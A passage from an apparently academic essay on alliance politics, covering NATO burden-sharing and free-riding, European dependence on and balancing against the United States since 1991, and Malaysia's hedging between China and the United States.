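Plümper and Neumayer also rejected the original test, because comparing levels of spending cannot show that Denmark was free-riding. The United States kept troops and fleets around the world, while Denmark had few military interests beyond the North Atlantic. The American defence share would therefore have been higher than the Danish one even if neither country had taken NATO into account.

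They looked at growth in spending instead. For each smaller ally between 1956 and 1988, they estimated how much its spending grew when American spending grew, and how much it grew when Soviet spending rose faster than American. They added the two responses and called the ally a free-rider if the sum was below 1, as it would be with responses of 0.5 and 0.2. The vast majority were free-riders. But the larger of these allies free-rode no less than the smaller ones, which contradicts the prediction about size. With Portugal excluded, allies free-rode less if they bordered a Warsaw Pact country or lay just across the water from one, and more if their capitals were far from Moscow.

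Growth rates are also an imperfect measure. Part of the American increase in the 1960s paid for the war in Vietnam, and part of the later Soviet increase went to the Chinese border. A European government that did not match those increases was not necessarily exploiting its allies.

In 2021, the political scientist Josh Alley tested the claim about size on 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, according to PoliSciData's summary of the study, *Free-Riding in Alliances?*. He found that free-riding based on economic weight is unusual, according to Statecraft Lab (2021), the research group he belonged to. The group suggested this may be because alliance security is less of a collective good than the theory assumes, or because members bargain over what each contributes. There could still be a good deal of free-riding inside NATO, since many of the other alliances had no protector as dominant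 as the United States.

*The likelihood of local allies free-riding* (Elias, 2017) came closer to testing the mechanism. It examined 144 American requests to local allies during the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The allies free-rode about 45 per cent of the time, and their behaviour depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit, as the collective-goods model implies. However, a government fighting rebels on its own soil is in a very different position from a small NATO member such as Belgium.

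Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. NATO's definition of defence spending includes soldiers' pensions, which don't add to deterrence. Conscripts cost little, so budgets understate the size of a conscript army. Some scholars add peacekeeping and foreign aid, which can change the ranking of allies. Researchers also cannot observe what Belgium would spend if NATO did not exist. A low budget may also reflect a belief that the danger is small. A Cato Institute paper cites the political scientist Christopher Fettweis, who argued in 2011 that Europe faced no serious threat, in which case its small budgets were nonbalancing rather than free-riding.

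### From 2 per cent to 5

In 2006, NATO's defence ministers first agreed on a guideline that allies spend 2 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence, but most allies ignored it. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the heads of government adopted the guideline at their summit in Wales. In 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they made 2 per cent a minimum.

At The Hague in June 2025, NATO allies set a target of spending 5 per cent of GDP on defence and related purposes by 2035, though Spain obtained an exemption. NATO (2026) divides this into at least 3.5 per cent for core defence, such as troops and weapons, and up to 1.5 per cent for related purposes, such as protecting infrastructure and networks. Allies must submit annual plans for reaching the target, which NATO will review in 2029.

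The table gives core defence spending as a percentage of GDP. The figures up to 2024 come from NATO (2025). The 2026 figures are NATO estimates that Reuters reported in July (Bayer, 2026, *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP on core*).

| Ally | 2014 | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 0.88 | 1.95 | 3.09 | 5.33 |
| Estonia | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.37 | 5.1 |
| Latvia | 0.97 | 2.16 | 3.36 | 4.92 |
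| Poland | 1.86 | 2.19 | 3.79 | 4.68 |
| Greece | 2.24 | 3.66 | 2.74 | 3.65 |
| United States | 3.71 | 3.48 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Germany | 1.16 | 1.43 | 2.00 | 2.69 |
| United Kingdom | 2.14 | 2.29 | 2.33 | 2.56 |
| France | 1.82 | 1.90 | 2.03 | 2.22 |
| Italy | 1.13 | 1.52 | 1.50 | 2.1 |
| Belgium | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.29 | 2.0 |
| European allies and Canada together | 1.40 | 1.63 | 1.99 | 2.53 |

Five allies already spend more than 3.5 per cent of GDP on defence, and NATO expects 17 to reach 1.5 per cent on defence-related spending this year (*Defence Investment Update*, 2026). The European allies and Canada now account for 42.7 per cent of the alliance's total defence spending, up from 30.3 per cent in 2021, according to *Defence Spending* (2026) by ICDS, an Estonian research centre.

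NATO's early spending figures can be too high. In March 2026 its secretary general, Mark Rutte, reported that every ally had reached 2 per cent of GDP in 2025. By July NATO had replaced the allies' planned spending with their actual spending, and three had fallen short: the Czech Republic at 1.86 per cent, Slovenia at 1.57 and Albania at 1.48.

The link between an ally's GDP and the share of it spent on defence had almost disappeared by 2024. The rank correlation across the 31 allies with armed forces was about 0.1, using the same method Olson and Zeckhauser applied to 1964. They had expected some exceptions, since a country on the enemy's border may value defence more than a distant one. But in their simple model, that isn't enough to explain Lithuania's spending. The United States spends about 850 billion dollars a year, and Lithuania would add to a purely collective good only if it valued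 the total more than the United States does. Lithuania must be buying something else, such as forces that could hold its own territory in the first days of a war, or insurance in case the Americans don't come.

### Russia, Washington or doubt

Governments have given both Russia and American demands as reasons for spending more, but the timing suggests that Russia mattered more. *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that real spending by European allies and Canada rose 33 per cent over the eight years to 2022 and 54 per cent over the next three. Donald Trump berated the allies throughout his first term, but their spending grew by only about 4 to 6 per cent a year from 2017 to 2020. In 2024, before he returned to office, it grew by nearly 19 per cent, or about 15 per cent without Sweden, which joined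 that year. He was already campaigning, however, so some governments may have been preparing for his return.

Spending increases also follow geography. The National (2026) found in NATO's data that the steepest came in Poland, the Baltic states and the Nordic countries. Spain, at the other end of the continent, has ruled out going above 2.1 per cent. Public finances matter too. Germany exempted defence from its constitutional borrowing limits, while Britain, France and Italy are struggling to find the funds.

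American pressure explains the spending increases in countries far from Russia better than the Russian threat does. In 2024 Belgium, Canada, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal and Spain all spent between 1.2 and 1.6 per cent of GDP. Their estimates for 2025 were all 2.00 or 2.01 per cent. Six governments would be unlikely to arrive at the same number by separately reassessing the Russian army, so they were probably trying to meet the 2 per cent target. American pressure probably also explains why the new target is as high as 5 per cent, a figure that Trump had demanded.

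The effect of doubt about American protection on spending is harder to isolate, because such doubt only matters to a country that fears someone. In June 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a six-month review of US forces in Europe. Asked on 2 December whether he would defend the allies under Article 5, Trump avoided answering and talked about their spending, according to *Trump hoidus NATO kaitsekohustuse kinnitamisest* (2026), a report by Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR. The collective-goods model predicts that such doubt can lead an ally to spend more. If B in the example came to believe that A would supply only 15 units in a crisis, B would add 5 to reach its target of 20, but C would still add nothing.

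The allies' purchases give some clue to their motives. At the Ankara summit in July 2026, NATO announced joint purchases of refuelling aircraft, surveillance drones and early-warning systems, all of which the allies now rely on the United States to provide. Governments that only wanted to please Washington could raise soldiers' pay or buy American tanks instead. The purchases fit better with governments expecting to fight without the Americans, although the surveillance drones are American.

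### Dependence on a protector

The allies were free-riding on American protection against Moscow, not failing to balance against American power. The lack of a European counterweight to the United States after 1991 is a separate question. Belgium was not necessarily underbalancing against Moscow either, because NATO could deter an attack without a larger Belgian contribution.

However, free-riding leaves an ally dependent. If A left the alliance in the example, B would supply 20 units and C none, so their combined defence would fall by two-thirds. In practice it would fall further at first, because armies take years to build.

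The protector may want its allies to spend less than it does. *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, a review in The National Interest of Brian Blankenship's book on burden-sharing, describes unequal burdens as partly a conscious American choice, since a patron can keep its influence over larger allies by limiting their military strength. In a related argument, Lanoszka writes in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that if the Europeans appear to be free-riding, it is because they agreed with the United States during the Cold War not to acquire nuclear weapons. Britain and France built them anyway, but West Germany, the ally that worried both superpowers most, did not.

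Higher defence spending reduces this dependence only if it pays for forces that can operate without the protector. An air force that flies American aircraft needs American spare parts and software updates whether its government spends 2 or 5 per cent of GDP on defence.

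## Western Europe and American power since 1991

Western Europe accepted its dependence on the United States during the Cold War because it feared the Soviet Union more than it minded American influence. The Soviet threat ended in 1991, but Western Europe remained dependent. American troop numbers in Europe fell from about 350,000 in 1990 to 65,000 in 2019 (Meijer 2022, *Illusions of Autonomy*, lecture at Oxford), and most European governments wanted the remaining troops to stay. These governments also cut their own forces, and none of them formed an alliance to check the United States.

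In theory, Western European states had the means to balance against the United States. For most of the 1990s and 2000s, the combined economy of the European Union (EU) was roughly as large as the American one, and Britain and France had nuclear weapons.

### Four explanations

The American lead may have been too large to match, as Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*. The United States was the first leading state in modern history to be ahead in wealth, arms and technology at once. A coalition could not easily close the gap, because allies produce less power together than a single state with the same resources. A rival would also have to dominate its own region before it could challenge the United States, and its neighbours would resist. If Germany had armed to match the United States, it would have frightened France and Poland first. Wohlforth expected American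 dominance to be durable and peaceful, and thought the main danger to it was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs.

This explanation works for Germany or France individually. It works for Europe as a whole only if Europeans could not combine their resources, so it depends partly on divisions among them.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, doubted that the lack of a coalition against the United States was a puzzle. They examined great-power coalitions over five centuries and separated the European system of land powers from the global system of trade and navies. In Europe, states often combined against the leading land power. In the global system, greater concentration of power led to fewer and smaller coalitions against the leader, and alliances with the leading sea power were larger and more frequent than alliances against it.

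*Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), excerpted on the blog American Power, argues that states fear a leading land power more than a leading sea power because a large army can cross a frontier, occupy territory and replace a government, while a navy mostly protects trade. It grants that others may resent a sea power's economic dominance, but considers this resentment slight compared with the fear of invasion. Land powers also ally with the leading sea power to get help against a threatening neighbour. The rarity of alliances against sea powers may have other causes, though. Only a handful of states have ever led at sea, and Wohlforth's explanation is that potential rivals may have left them alone because they were too strong to fight.

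A third possibility is that Europeans benefited from American dominance. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argued that the United States had tied itself to institutions such as NATO, which made its behaviour more predictable and gave weaker members some say. Europeans got access to American markets and protection they did not fully pay for. The American presence also reassured them about one another, and a War on the Rocks commentary still described it as a backstop against renewed rivalry within Europe. This argument is hard to separate from Levy and Thompson's, because a government that benefits from a strong power will usually find it less threatening.

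The remaining explanation is that European governments could not act together even when they wanted to. EU defence decisions generally require unanimity, and a Berlin Policy Journal article lists national sovereignty, status, protection of domestic arms firms and the lack of a common strategic culture as obstacles. Mali is a useful test because nobody there was trying to balance the United States. When the country faced collapse in 2013, European governments agreed that somebody had to act, but they left a joint battlegroup on standby and France intervened. *Europe's strategic cacophony* (de France and Witney, 2013) examined the security strategies of all 27 EU members and found many of them out of date. If these governments could not send a battlegroup they already had, they were unlikely to build forces to rival the American ones.

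The explanations overlap on the period before 2025, but they differ on what Europe should do if the United States becomes more threatening.

| Explanation | Why Europe built no counterweight | What to expect if American intentions worsen |
|---|---|---|
| The lead was too large | No coalition Europe could form would have matched it | Little military balancing, because the gap remains |
| A distant sea power threatens less | The United States wanted markets, not European land | Balancing begins if it claims European territory |
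| Europeans gained from the American-led order | Opposing it would have put trade and protection at risk | Support weakens as the benefits shrink |
| Divided governments could not act together | They disagreed about threats, money and command | Separate national responses and quarrels over joint ones |

### Peacekeeping forces as evidence

At Saint-Malo in December 1998, Britain and France declared that the EU needed the capacity for "autonomous action" in crises. A year later EU leaders set a goal of being able to send up to 60,000 troops abroad within 60 days and keep them there for a year. Most EU members already belonged to NATO, so it was not obvious why they wanted a second defence organisation.

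The political scientist Barry Posen argued in a 2006 article that Europeans were mildly balancing against American power. He thought they wanted some ability to act alone because they worried that a country with no equal might drag them into its quarrels or ignore theirs. He did not claim that they feared an American attack. Jolyon Howorth and Anand Menon denied in 2009 that this was balancing. They argued that realists had misread the purpose of the EU's security policy and the nature of its institutions, which were badly suited to confronting anyone. In their view, governments had mainly wanted to deal with crises such as the Balkan wars, in which Europe had depended on American aircraft.

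Part of this disagreement is about what counts as balancing. If balancing means building up capacity in order to check a stronger power, a force designed to manage without American help does not qualify, even though it reduces American influence. The way the EU has used its forces also supports Howorth and Menon. When it took over peacekeeping in Bosnia from NATO in 2004, it ran the operation from NATO's military headquarters, which governments planning to resist Washington would hardly have done.

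Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, is better evidence for Posen. European governments paid for it even though the United States already provided GPS free of charge, partly because the American armed forces controlled GPS and could restrict it. The American defence department objected, fearing that Galileo's signals would interfere with its own. In 2004 the two sides agreed on signals that would let the United States jam Galileo locally without disrupting GPS. Europe gained independence from an American service but accepted that the United States could block Galileo in a war zone.

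### Iraq and soft balancing

In 2005 the international security scholars Robert Pape and T. V. Paul proposed that states were resisting the United States through soft balancing, the use of diplomacy, international institutions and economic measures to delay a strong power's plans or make them harder to carry out. Pape warned that soft balancing could lead to military balancing if American policy remained aggressive.

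Opposition to the invasion of Iraq was their main example. Early in 2003 France, Germany and Russia jointly called for more time for weapons inspections, and France threatened to veto a United Nations resolution authorising war. On 1 March Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops open a northern front from Turkish territory. The United States had to change its invasion plan and went to war without the resolution. In April the leaders of France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg proposed a separate European military planning headquarters. Britain objected, and the EU settled for a small planning cell.

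Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005) that states oppose one another's policies all the time, so an analyst who claims that a state is balancing has to show that it acted because of American power. They thought economic interests, regional security concerns, policy disagreements and domestic politics explained the cases better. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, had narrowly won re-election in September 2002 while opposing an unpopular war. Turkish legislators feared trouble on their border with Iraq and faced a hostile public.

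Their objection is persuasive for Germany, which let American forces use its bases and airspace throughout the war and sent its own soldiers to guard American barracks. It is less persuasive for France, whose president, Jacques Chirac, openly wanted a world with several centres of power. But he also had doubts about this particular war and would probably have opposed it anyway. In January 2003 the leaders of eight other European countries, including Britain, Spain, Italy and Poland, published a letter supporting Washington. European governments were therefore too divided to balance effectively, and many did not want to.

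### Strategic cacophony

The most detailed case that division among Europeans matters concerns Russia. In *Illusions of Autonomy*, Meijer and Brooks (2021) asked whether Europeans could defend themselves if the United States left completely. They concluded that Europeans would be unable to do so for a long time, because they are short of military capability and disagree deeply over national defence policy, especially over which threats matter most. They called this disagreement "strategic cacophony". Governments that cannot deter Russia without American help will also find it hard to challenge the United States.

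Meijer conceded in the Oxford lecture that a complete American departure was unlikely. They chose that scenario because American advocates of withdrawal wanted it and because it would give Europeans the strongest possible reason to cooperate. If it failed to unite them, a partial withdrawal would be less likely to succeed.

To measure the disagreement, they classified 29 countries by how each ranked Russia against other dangers. They started from the judgments of national experts and checked these against official strategies and intelligence assessments, interviewing senior officials where the evidence was unclear. The countries fell into five groups:

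- Russia was unimportant or no threat for Ireland and for much of southern and south-eastern Europe, which worried more about the Mediterranean, migration and terrorism.
- France, Austria, Croatia and Switzerland saw Russia as a threat but ranked other dangers higher.
- Germany, Britain, Belgium, Denmark and the Netherlands gave Russia and other dangers roughly equal weight.
- Several central and northern European countries ranked Russia first but had other serious concerns.
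- For Poland, Finland and the Baltic states, Russia was the dominant threat by far.

Meijer and Brooks expected an American departure to move Germany and Britain one group closer to Poland's view. They thought France would stay in its group because it cared most about Africa and the Mediterranean, and that it might even side with Russia. Even if every country moved one group closer to Poland's view, most of the differences between them would remain.

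Between 1990 and 2020, European countries' stocks of main battle tanks fell by 85 per cent, artillery by 56 per cent and armoured personnel carriers by 54 per cent. The number of active troops fell by almost 60 per cent. Much of the remaining equipment was out of order. In 2018, for example, fewer than half of Germany's Eurofighter and Tornado combat aircraft were available.

New tanks would not be enough, because modern forces also need satellites, surveillance aircraft and communications to find targets and coordinate attacks. Europeans had few of these and too few trained people to run them. In Libya in 2011, the United States had to supply much of the aerial refuelling, the intelligence and the means to suppress air defences. Europe had no joint headquarters that could run a large war without the Americans, and Meijer doubted that France would accept permanent German command. European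 states made about 80 per cent of their arms purchases nationally rather than jointly, and the EU had 16 major military shipyards while the United States had two.

Posen had already defended the opposite view in *Europe can defend itself* (2020), arguing that Europe was in a better position than the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research centre, had suggested. Brooks and Meijer replied in *Europe Cannot Defend Itself* (2021) that Europeans could not pool their forces without an integrated command and better surveillance and communications. Posen still disagrees in *How Europe Can Deter Russia*. He concedes that Europe has fewer satellites, tanker aircraft and air defences than its commanders want, but argues that it has many of them, along with hundreds of thousands of troops, and mainly needs to concentrate what it has. In another article, he proposes assembling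 that force in Poland because it blocks Russia's route west, and notes that Europe has three times Russia's population and many times its wealth.

The war in Ukraine has provided some evidence for each side of the debate. Russia failed to conquer Ukraine, which is much poorer than Germany or France, and this suggests that Brooks and Meijer overrated the Russian army. But Ukraine relied heavily on American intelligence, and European governments could not fully replace it when Washington stopped sharing it for several days in March 2025.

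France has also moved further than Meijer and Brooks predicted. In its strategic review of July 2025, the French government described Russia as the most direct threat to French and allied interests. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought about much of the convergence in European threat perceptions that they doubted an American withdrawal could produce. But Fiott (2026) finds that this convergence has not produced a common strategic outlook. SETA's *European Security at a Crossroads* (2026) still describes eastern states preparing for a Russian attack, southern states worried about migration and instability, and larger western powers trying to address every threat. Spain's refusal to accept NATO's new spending target is consistent with these differences.

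### Tariffs and Greenland

From 2025 the United States gave Europeans new reasons to doubt its intentions. In July 2025, after threatening the EU with a 30 per cent tariff, Trump agreed to cap tariffs on most European goods at 15 per cent. The EU promised to abolish its tariffs on American industrial products. The historian Phillips O'Brien described the result as an unequal relationship that Trump had forced on Europe.

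The tariff dispute is an unusually good test of the claim that division explains Europe's weakness, because in trade, unlike defence, the European Commission negotiates for all member states. The EU economy is also large enough to hurt the American one. Governments disagreed about how hard to retaliate, but the EU had a list of possible counter-tariffs on 93 billion euros of American goods. It still accepted worse terms. Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said the agreement was also about security and Ukraine. China, which needs no American protection, answered American tariffs that year with its own tariffs and restrictions on rare-earth exports, and obtained a truce.

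The dispute over Greenland was a more direct test of Levy and Thompson's explanation, because Trump was demanding land. The island is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, a NATO member. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out taking it by force. He renewed his demand a year later, and several European countries sent small groups of soldiers to a Danish-led exercise on the island. On 17 January 2026 he threatened Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Britain with a 10 per cent tariff from February, rising to 25 per cent in June, until they agreed to a sale.

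In a joint statement, the eight governments supported Denmark, said the exercise threatened nobody, and described Arctic security as an interest they shared with the United States. EU leaders discussed using the counter-tariffs and the anti-coercion instrument, a law that allows wider trade restrictions against a country that uses economic pressure. On 21 January Trump ruled out force, met NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte, and withdrew the tariff threat, citing a framework for a future deal.

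European governments resisted more firmly than they had over the 15 per cent tariff, which supports the view that threats to territory matter more than bad terms of trade. But the allied contingents, initially only a few dozen soldiers, could not have stopped an American landing, although they would have made one politically harder. It is also unclear how much they influenced Trump, because American share prices had fallen sharply the day before he backed down. The episode also does not show that Europe was underbalancing, since that would require an aggressor that nothing could satisfy, and Trump dropped his threat within days.

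### What the defence loans are for

In March 2025, weeks after Trump's return to office, the European Commission proposed Security Action for Europe (SAFE), a programme of up to 150 billion euros in loans for buying weapons, mostly jointly. The member states adopted it in May. In its defence white paper that March, the Commission identified Russia as the main military threat to Europe and warned that the United States considered itself overcommitted there and wanted to reduce its role.

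The distribution of the loans mainly reflects fear of Russia. Nineteen countries applied, and in September 2025 the Commission allotted Poland about 43.7 billion euros, far more than any other country. Poland is also among Europe's most enthusiastic buyers of American weapons. If the main purpose had been independence from Washington, France would more likely have been the largest borrower.

The purchasing rules also serve to reduce the control that Washington could exercise over European forces. Components from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few closely associated countries may generally make up no more than 35 per cent of a product's component costs. For complex systems such as air defences, the contractor must also be able to change the design without a foreign government's permission. These conditions do little to help Europe fight Russia in the short run, since they exclude some weapons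 it could buy sooner.

The timing also suggests that Washington influenced the EU's decision. In 2023, the second year of Russia's full-scale war, the EU created two funds for joint arms purchases and ammunition production, worth 300 million and 500 million euros. Those funds gave grants and SAFE provides loans, so the amounts are not directly comparable, but the increase in scale came after the change of administration in Washington. Georganta (2025), in *From Reliance to Resilience*, gives both Russian pressure and the American shift towards Asia as reasons for European autonomy. SAFE addressed both concerns, since its money went largely to countries worried about Russia and its rules limited dependence on the United States.

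Public documents probably understate European distrust of Washington. ECFR's *Building Europeans' capacity to defend themselves* advised governments to prepare for American disengagement without causing it, and to present their efforts as taking on more of the burden. Officials who follow that advice will write about Russia and burden-sharing whatever their other motives. Denmark's military intelligence service was blunter in its December 2025 assessment, warning that the United States was using economic power to impose its will and no longer ruled out military force, even against allies.

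Denmark's arms purchases show how hard it is to act on such a warning. In September 2025 it chose a French-Italian long-range air defence system over the American Patriot. A month later it announced it would buy 16 more American F-35 fighters. According to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, the United States supplied 64 per cent of the major arms imported by European NATO members between 2020 and 2024, up from 52 per cent in the previous five years.

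Alternatives to American aircraft are limited. Rough and Kasapoglu, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, point out that the manufacturer of the French Rafale already has 188 aircraft to deliver between 2026 and 2033. The Eurofighter and the Swedish Gripen contain American parts subject to American export rules, and the Gripen's engine comes from General Electric. The EU has also promised to buy more from the United States, in the August 2025 joint statement that set out their trade agreement. Similar worries about American control now affect European investment in AI.

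### Dependence and distrust

Europeans became more determined to act without the United States in 2025, after American behaviour changed. The American military lead over Europe had not suddenly grown, so its size cannot explain the shift. The change in behaviour supports explanations based on intentions. Trade benefits also shrank and an ally's territory came under threat, but no European military coalition formed against the United States. This counts against the view that a shared interest in the American-led order was the main reason Europeans had not balanced.

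Only protection against Russia remains, and this part of Levy and Thompson's argument has held up best. Land powers ally with the leading sea power when they fear a neighbour, and Europeans now fear Russia more than they did in 2010. That would explain why they accepted an unequal trade agreement while spending more on their own defence. SETA describes the result as a managed reduction of dependence on the United States rather than full autonomy. Under the definitions used here, European governments are balancing Russia and insuring themselves against American abandonment or pressure, but they are hardly balancing American power.

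Researchers cannot use the recent record to separate the effects of the size of America's lead and Europe's division, because Europe might be large enough to match the United States, but only if it were united. They also cannot use it to learn how Europeans would treat a hostile United States if Russia posed no threat to them. The years before 2014 came closest to that situation, but few Europeans then thought the United States was hostile.

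## Malaysia: hedging between China and the United States

Malaysia is a standard example of hedging because it has declined to take sides among the great powers for half a century. China is its largest trading partner but also claims waters where Malaysia produces gas. The United States is one of its main export markets and trains with its armed forces. European governments trust Washington less than they did, but stay close to Washington because they fear Russia. Malaysia has no enemy as obvious as Russia, and no ally has promised by treaty to fight for it.

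The Malaysian political scientist Kuik Cheng-Chwee explained this policy in *The Essence of Hedging* (2008) and has revised his account several times, most recently in *Theorizing Hedging* (2026). He also led the team that wrote Malaysia's 2020 defence white paper, so he knows how its officials think, though he may see their policy as more deliberate than an outsider would.

### Insurance against both powers

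In *Getting hedging right* (2021), Kuik writes that a hedging state stays uncommitted and also pursues opposite measures towards the competing powers, so that it has a fallback position. The measures should offset one another's risks. If trade with China exposes Malaysia to Chinese pressure, Malaysia can turn to the United States for support through their military ties. If the United States loses interest in Asia, Malaysia still has working relations with China.

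Kuik (2008), in *Rising Dragon, Crouching Tigers?*, divided hedging into five policies. Three bring gains while relations with the strong power are good: trading with it despite political differences, drawing it into regular talks and institutions, and supporting it on selected issues. The other two limit the damage if relations go wrong: keeping other powers involved so that none dominates the region, and maintaining armed forces and defence partnerships without aiming them at a particular enemy. A government is hedging only if it combines policies of both kinds.

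Kuik found that Malaysia used all five policies, including siding with China on selected issues, which Singapore refused to do. From the mid-1990s, for example, Malaysia agreed with Beijing that the claimants in the South China Sea should settle their disputes without outside mediators.

In *Explaining Hedging* (2024), Kuik describes hedgers as mixing deference (saying yes to a stronger power and showing it respect) with defiance (saying no). "Light" hedgers play down dangers, act quietly and defer more than they defy, while "heavy" hedgers are readier to oppose the stronger power openly. He classes Malaysia as a light hedger and Vietnam as a heavy one, and thinks the Philippines is now balancing against China.

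Kuik expects a state to hedge when it is unsure both who threatens it and who would protect it. A state that is sure of both will balance. One that is sure of the threat but has no reliable protector will bandwagon for safety, and one that has a reliable protector and faces no serious threat will bandwagon for profit.

Malaysia's early history fits this scheme. After independence in 1957, it relied on a defence agreement with Britain and treated China, which supported communist insurgents in the region, as an enemy. Then Britain decided to withdraw its forces from Southeast Asia, and in 1969 Richard Nixon told America's Asian allies to take responsibility for their own defence. Malaysia joined the Non-Aligned Movement in 1970. In 1971 it replaced the British agreement with an arrangement that obliges Britain, Australia and New Zealand only to consult if there is an attack on Malaysia or Singapore.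 In 1974 it became the first member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to open diplomatic relations with China.

### What ruling politicians need at home

Uncertainty about threats and protectors may explain why a state hedges, but not how heavily. Kuik starts from the premise that no single policy gives a small state the most security, prosperity and autonomy at once. An alliance, for instance, provides protection but takes away some autonomy. When an attack is imminent, security comes first. At other times, he argues, ruling politicians set priorities according to what justifies their own rule, which he calls legitimation.

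All governments justify their power by some mixture of results such as growth and order, procedures such as elections and the rule of law, and appeals to a shared identity such as nation or religion. In Malaysia growth matters most, partly because appeals to Malay or Muslim identity leave out the large ethnic Chinese and Indian minorities. But no government can last long without Malay support, and every government must avoid looking weak on sovereignty.

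Politicians then rank foreign risks by the harm each could do to these sources of authority. They play up some risks and play down others, a process Kuik calls "riskification". Finally, they choose policies whose drawbacks do not damage the source of authority they depend on most.

Suppose a Chinese coastguard ship approaches a Malaysian gas field. The government wants the gas revenue and the trade with China, and a clash would endanger both. Abandoning the field would sacrifice the revenue and look like surrender. American warships might deter China, but they could draw Malaysia into a war and would anger Malay Muslim voters who resent American support for Israel. The government will therefore probably keep producing gas, complain to Beijing in private, say little in public, and avoid publicizing its cooperation with the US Navy.

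In 2008 Kuik argued that rulers' need to justify their authority, not the growth of China's relative power in itself, determined Malaysian and Singaporean policy. In his later work, external conditions explain when states start and stop hedging, and domestic politics explains how they hedge. The later version is easier to defend, but domestic politics explains less in it.

### Railways and exercises

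Malaysia's trade with China rose from 2.4 billion dollars in 1995 to 19.3 billion in 2004. China was Malaysia's main trading partner by the late 2000s and had become a principal investor by the mid-2010s. The largest Chinese-backed project is the East Coast Rail Link, which Prime Minister Najib Razak's government agreed to in 2016.

Two years later Mahathir Mohamad defeated Najib after campaigning against his Chinese deals. Mahathir suspended the railway and two other projects linked to China, and in 2019 he renegotiated the railway contract, cutting the price by about a third. He spared Beijing embarrassment by blaming Najib for the original terms. He also endorsed China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and defended the Chinese telecoms company Huawei when Washington was trying to keep it out of other countries' networks. Kuik thinks Mahathir offset his defiance of China with conspicuous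 deference.

Malaysia has been much quieter about its military cooperation with the United States. Prime Minister Mahathir set up a joint training and consultation group with the Americans in 1984 without announcing it in the Malaysian press. In 2002 Najib, then defence minister, told an audience in Washington that the relationship was "an all too well-kept secret". Kuik attributes the secrecy partly to fear of provoking China and partly to Malay Muslim hostility to American policy in the Middle East.

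Malaysia has also limited its relationship with the United States. In 2004 it joined Indonesia in rejecting an American proposal to deploy forces against pirates and terrorists in the Strait of Malacca. It has held exercises with the Chinese navy since 2015 and bought four patrol ships from China. But Haacke reports more than 75 military activities with American forces in *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia*, so Malaysia's ties with the two powers are far from equal. Kuik accepts this, and uses "equidistance", Malaysia's own term, to mean refusing to take sides overall while cooperating with each power where it is most useful.

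### Chinese ships near the gas fields

China has kept an almost permanent presence in waters claimed by Malaysia since about 2013. In April 2020 a Chinese survey ship followed the *West Capella*, a drillship working for the national oil company Petronas. American and Australian warships then exercised nearby, apparently to support Malaysia. Malaysia denied there had been a standoff. Its foreign minister, Hishammuddin Hussein, warned that warships in the area could raise tensions and lead to miscalculation, and said Malaysia was talking to both China and the United States. Kuik infers that the government feared being caught in a great-power conflict more than it feared the survey ship.

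Malaysia has sometimes been less restrained. When 16 Chinese military aircraft flew within about 60 nautical miles of Sarawak in May 2021, the air force called the flight a threat to national sovereignty, and Hishammuddin announced that he would summon the Chinese ambassador. But the government did not adopt a new defence policy in response. When a Chinese coastguard vessel patrolled Malaysian waters in early 2024, the government kept quiet again.

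Malaysia also kept drilling. In September 2024 Anwar Ibrahim, prime minister since 2022, said that the country would continue to explore for oil and gas in the area despite Chinese objections. Malaysia has not given up the gas, so its deference to China is mostly in tone.

### Tariffs and summits, 2025–2026

In April 2025 Trump announced a 24 per cent tariff on Malaysian goods and suspended it a week later. Xi Jinping visited Malaysia that month, and Anwar told him the country stood "with the Chinese government, for the well-being of our people". Malaysia meanwhile continued its close security cooperation with the United States (Marston, 2025, *Southeast Asia deepens hedging amid Trump 2.0 turbulence*).

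Malaysia chaired ASEAN that year. At its May summit, ASEAN expressed "deep concern" about the tariffs, which allowed Malaysia to complain as one of ten governments rather than alone. Kuik (2022), in *Hedging via Institutions*, calls using ASEAN this way "group hedging", although he thinks its members' interests often coincide without much coordination.

Malaysia did not retaliate, and in August the United States set its tariff on Malaysian goods at 19 per cent. On 26 October, Trump and Anwar signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur that kept the 19 per cent rate but exempted some goods. In return, Malaysia promised not to ban or cap exports of rare earths to the United States. It also agreed to adopt equivalent measures in certain cases where the United States restricts imports from another country on economic or national security grounds. Two days later, also in Kuala Lumpur, ASEAN and China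 signed an upgrade to their free-trade agreement. On 30 October, Malaysia and the United States signed a memorandum on defence cooperation, which Malaysian officials had been pursuing since at least 2024.

The summit calendar partly explains why the three agreements came within five days, so their timing is weaker evidence of deliberate hedging than it appears. The clause on import restrictions is also hard to reconcile with keeping an equal distance from China and the United States. China is the most likely target of such restrictions, and a hedging state would normally avoid promising to copy them. China's commerce ministry expressed serious concern about the clause, while Malaysian ministers insisted that they would decide for themselves how to apply it.

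Malaysia had not brought the agreement into force by February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling weakened the threat that had led Malaysia to make concessions, though Trump quickly imposed a temporary tariff on most imports under another law.

### Four definitions and one policy

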